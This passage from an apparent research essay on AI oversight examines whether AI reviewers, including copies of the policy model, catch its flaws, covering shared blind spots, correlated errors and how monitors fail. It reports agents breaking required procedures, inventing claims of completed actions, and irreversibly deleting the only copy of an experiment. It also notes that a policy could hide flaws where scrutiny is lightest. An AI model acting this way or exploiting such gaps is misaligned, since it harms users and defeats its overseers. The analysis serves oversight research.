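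Even with the full record, the judge missed some faults. When the program added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record, the judge that checked each step usually approved the run. It reliably caught only one of the four invented sentences. Real mistakes also differed from the inserted ones. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 cases, and a program found faults in 13. The judge that saw every step flagged only 6 of these. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs in which the program found nothing wrong. Qwen2.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better on the full record, though no model could do better on the first row.

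Work on more capable agents suggests that such hidden faults are common. *Beyond Task Completion*, a 2026 evaluation of agents built on GPT-5 and other models, found that between 27 and 78 percent of runs counted as successes had broken the required procedure. Some of these violations may be trivial, like the cases in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) where an agent added up prices in its reply instead of using the required calculator. A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot was right 49.1 percent of the time on the recordings that Lù and colleagues used, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

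Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84.1 percent of the failed runs in the first two areas, the final step looked correct. They also gave six leading models the whole run and asked them to find the first mistake. The best found it in 26.8 percent of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3 percent of failed computer-use runs. Within each area, the models' errors were largest on the longest runs. The models were better at detecting whether a run contained a mistake, but each was biased. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failed runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent. An assistant can therefore fail to use the policy's context even when it receives all of it.

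Reading all this material also takes a lot of compute. In the study by Lù and colleagues, GPT-5.5 processed about 500,000 tokens for each recording it judged, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1.4 million. Shared context can introduce shared errors. Pan and colleagues found that a judge became too generous when it had seen the author's earlier drafts.

Some context exists only in people's heads. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) notes that a reviewer with the full repository still has to guess what the developer intended. During training, the checker can have this kind of context, because the developer knows what the task was supposed to test and can provide that information. OpenAI's training-time checks use such information, which the deployed reviewer lacks, so a check that works well in training may work less well once people start to rely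 on it.

### When the assistant can simply have more

The natural reply is that the developer controls the resources. If the assistant needs an hour, the repository and a complete log, the developer can supply them, and can give the assistant more than the policy had. Leike made this reply in his example of an assistant that checks a textbook. It is a good reply for work that can wait, such as a proof or a program change that nobody has installed yet. The results on reasoning time and OpenAI's experience with repository access support it.

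Pandit and colleagues' evidence that verifying is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. They found that models usually judged a larger share of the steps in their own proofs correctly than they had written correctly. But a judge that approves every step matches the share written correctly. If 70 percent of the steps are right, it judges 70 percent of them correctly. Exceeding that share is therefore a low bar, especially since the weaker judges in the study approved nearly everything.

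The first limit on the reply is budget. The three strongest judges with tools in *AgentHorizon* cost between 40 and 66 cents per recording. If reviewing a pull request cost 40 cents, reviewing 100,000 a day would cost $40,000 a day, and reviewing each one 20 times would cost $800,000. Developers can spend more on the riskiest changes, and Trębacz recommends matching the level of scrutiny to the part of the codebase. This works well for accidental bugs, but a policy trying to hide something would have a reason to put it where the scrutiny is lightest.

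Human attention is even harder to expand. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer's comments found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. More computation produces more findings, or at best more reliable ones, but it does not give people more time to check them.

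People may respond by checking less. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz says OpenAI has already begun to see this happen. The better the reviewer gets, the more reasonable such reliance will seem. It is particularly risky because OpenAI has tuned the reviewer to leave out lower-confidence findings.

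Speed matters most when the assistant has to approve an action before it happens. The judge that checked each step in Mohammadi's test took about 10 seconds per case on a single workstation. At that rate, checking every step of a 121-step task would add about 20 minutes. A company might accept that delay for an overnight programming job, but not for an agent talking to a customer or responding to a cyberattack.

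A thorough review after a run comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, 75 percent of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as a success. An assistant with unlimited time could have worked out exactly what went wrong, but it could not have recovered the data.

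Developers could reserve the slow reviews for dangerous actions, but then a fast check would have to recognize those actions. A keyword search missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions in the study, and in 97 percent of them the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Backups and test environments make some irreversible actions reversible, which gives the assistant time to work. They would have saved the experiment, but they cannot recall an email or undo a payment to a stranger.

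## Whether copies share the same blind spots

Extra time, tools and context help an assistant only with flaws that it has some chance of noticing. A copy of the policy may be unable to notice some of the policy's flaws, because whatever caused the policy's mistake also keeps the copy from recognizing it. The capability-match claim relies on the assistant and the policy having a common origin, which can also give them the same blind spots.

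Suppose that copies of a model never notice a share b of the flaws in its work, and that each review pass has an independent chance p of finding any of the others. Then n passes find a share of

$$(1-b)\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]$$

If every copy misses the same 20 percent of flaws (b), and each pass has a 10 percent chance of finding any given one of the others (p), 20 passes find about 70 percent of all flaws, compared with 88 percent if there were no blind spots. No number of passes can find more than 80 percent. A developer who checked only with copies would eventually see new passes find nothing, and might conclude that no flaws were left.

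Sharing a model with the policy helps an assistant catch flaws that the policy knows about, such as the invented biases that the honest persona in Dietz and colleagues' work recognized and an outside reviewer often missed. But it also makes the assistant more likely to miss what the policy misses, such as a false belief that both picked up in pretraining. The strong version of the capability-match claim requires the assistant to catch both kinds of flaw, and making it more like the policy may improve it on the first kind while worsening it on the second.

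### How similar models' mistakes are

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

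Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, and c_exp is the same probability for two unrelated models of equal accuracy. With four options and 90 percent accuracy, c_exp is about 81.3 percent. If the models agree 90 percent of the time, the similarity is 0.46. When both models are wrong, the similarity rises only if they choose the same option.

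Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to difficult questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the test Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which explains part of the pattern. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

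Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Copies were already similar, but this trend makes the main alternative, a model from another developer, more like a copy. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues do not know what causes the trend.

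*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trend and includes two models that are nearly copies. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. The figure was 97 percent for a Llama model that handles images and the text-only model it appears to derive from. Further training had added the ability to handle images but left nearly all of the mistakes they shared unchanged.

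### Models judging their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study of whether models favor their own work, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could recognize its own 73.5 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the two weaker models to recognize their own summaries better also increased their preference for them. These models are long obsolete, and later studies have changed how one should interpret the result.

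A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined tasks with checkable answers, in cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was right 97 percent of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still preferred it 86 percent of the time. Models were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

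Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that the earlier work lacked. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge often preferred that one too. When they repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, this effect, which reflects uncertainty about hard questions rather than favoritism, accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

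This correction is more reassuring for people who rank models than for people who supervise them. Supervisors still have a problem when a judge approves its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Hiding the author's name will not help either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical questions and found that every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

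Authorship mattered much more in a study of questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models judged their own and one another's wrong answers. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing the errors were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time. Copies may fail together especially often on images because a model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again, however carefully it reasons afterwards.

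A model is sometimes better at finding its own mistakes than another model's. In mathematics, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so GPT-5 was better at finding its own errors than Gemini's.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why strong models gain so little from checking themselves. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks and measured the generation-verification gap for different pairings of model and verifier. Verifiers from other families helped most, and models helped least when checking their own answers. Qwen3 models already wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of their solutions, while older Llama models did so in 1 to 2 percent. Mistakes left in a Qwen3 solution have usually survived one check by the same model,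 so another adds little. Some of the advantage of verifiers from other families may be an artifact, though, because a strong verifier paired with other models often checks weaker work, whose errors are easier to find.

### An assistant from another family

The obvious remedy for shared blind spots is to build the assistant from another developer's model, but then premise 1 no longer holds, because the assistant doesn't start with the policy's knowledge. If the policy is the most capable model, the assistant will also be less capable than the policy. The developer can use both a copy and the other model, but then has to divide the computation between them.

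In the earlier example with 20 percent blind spots, suppose the outsider also never notices 20 percent of the flaws, and the copies never notice half of those either. Together, the copies and the outsider can find at most 90 percent of the flaws. The table shows the share of flaws found when copies do all the passes, and when copies and an outsider do half each.

| Reviewers | 20 passes | 100 passes |
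| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies only | 70% | 80% |
| Copies and an equally good outsider (10% chance per pass) | 75% | 90% |
| Copies and a weaker outsider (5% chance per pass) | 66% | 89% |

With 20 passes, the weaker outsider does more harm than good because it takes passes away from a better reviewer. With 100, the copies have already found every flaw they can see, so even a weak outsider is well worth including. An outsider is therefore most useful to a developer who has already done a lot of review.

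Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula for the trade-off. If two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one experiment, probes trained on the activations of 15 open models judged whether claims were true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If both checkers accept 20 percent of false claims, that difference would reduce the share that gets past both from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. The benefit would disappear if the checker from the other family accepted 26 percent. In the measured results, pairing across families lowered the share that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with this kind of probe, but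 raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The models judged a fixed set of claims, and errors may be more closely related when a copy checks the policy's own work.

Gorbett and colleagues can also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask both models about a pair of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But two models with the same false belief would accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the check would miss the error.

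The most favorable result for mixed review comes from a small study of documents and code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items and then inserted 150 errors into them. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Claude scored higher on code and GPT-5.4 on documents. Deliberately inserted errors are also a weak test of blind spots, because Claude might not have made the same errors by accident.

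Adding many outsiders has quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. The right answer in this test was the majority verdict of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may only be ways in which models read a sentence differently from most people.

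*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. On 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, every model was wrong. That is more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A vote among the models could therefore be right at most 94.8 percent of the time. The problems were not very hard by 2026 standards, so mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading may account for some of the 17. The limit also applies only to choosing among the models' answers, and a reviewer may be able to reject an answer without knowing the right one.

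### Changing the task instead of the model

A developer can also keep the copy and change what it does. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons this can work. A reviewer that compares several attempts can see where they disagree. It can also look up a doubtful claim that the policy did not check, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. In these cases, the reviewer has new evidence or a different question, even though its weights are the same.

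The work on medical images shows how specific the new question may have to be. Asking the model to solve the problem again usually reproduced the error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues instead had the model compare its answer with a rival answer and name a visible feature that would distinguish them. A new session of the same model then looked for that feature without knowing either answer, and the verdict depended on what it reported. This reduced the share of wrong answers that the models accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the original answer. The method works only if the model can produce a rival answer and see the feature, so it can't help when every copy misreads the image in the same way.

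Giving copies different roles does not ensure that they catch one another's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), every team consisted of copies of one Claude model, and their reviews of one another's work did not reliably make the result safer. On one task, a team of one manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Claude Mythos Preview worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases its programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone.

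This probably isn't evidence of shared blind spots, because the same model handled the danger much better when it worked alone, so it had the relevant knowledge. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, because agents in teams tested the whole program less often and ignored or explained away problems outside their own part. Making one copy responsible for safety and giving all of them a written safety specification brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. A different model might have had the same problem in the same role, but the study included no mixed teams.

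There is little evidence that training two copies differently gives them different blind spots. The Llama pair suggests that further training can leave shared mistakes almost unchanged, and Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes is stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Training a copy specifically to judge, as OpenAI and DeepSeek did, makes it find more flaws, but neither lab measured whether the flaws it still missed were the same ones the policy missed.

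### Combining people and AI

People learn differently from language models and should make different mistakes. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' forecast errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human forecasters answered different questions, so this comparison is only rough.

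In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to use this difference. An AI system with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. It judged each sentence 50 times, took the majority verdict, and used the share of agreeing verdicts as its confidence. The researchers kept its verdict when confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

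| Who judged | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| People alone (majority) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the unsure cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low (71.3 versus 60.5 percent). Seeing quotations from sources helped them, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they trusted it too much and did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. Once they had gained experience, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

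This method is least useful for blind spots. If the AI makes the same mistake in all 50 attempts, it is fully confident, and no person sees the sentence. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences that people did not review. Having people judge those too would have made the results worse, since the AI was right on about 92 percent of them and people on only about 82 percent. A developer could instead have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts very carefully. That would catch few of the errors but would give an estimate of how many there are, which the copies cannot provide.
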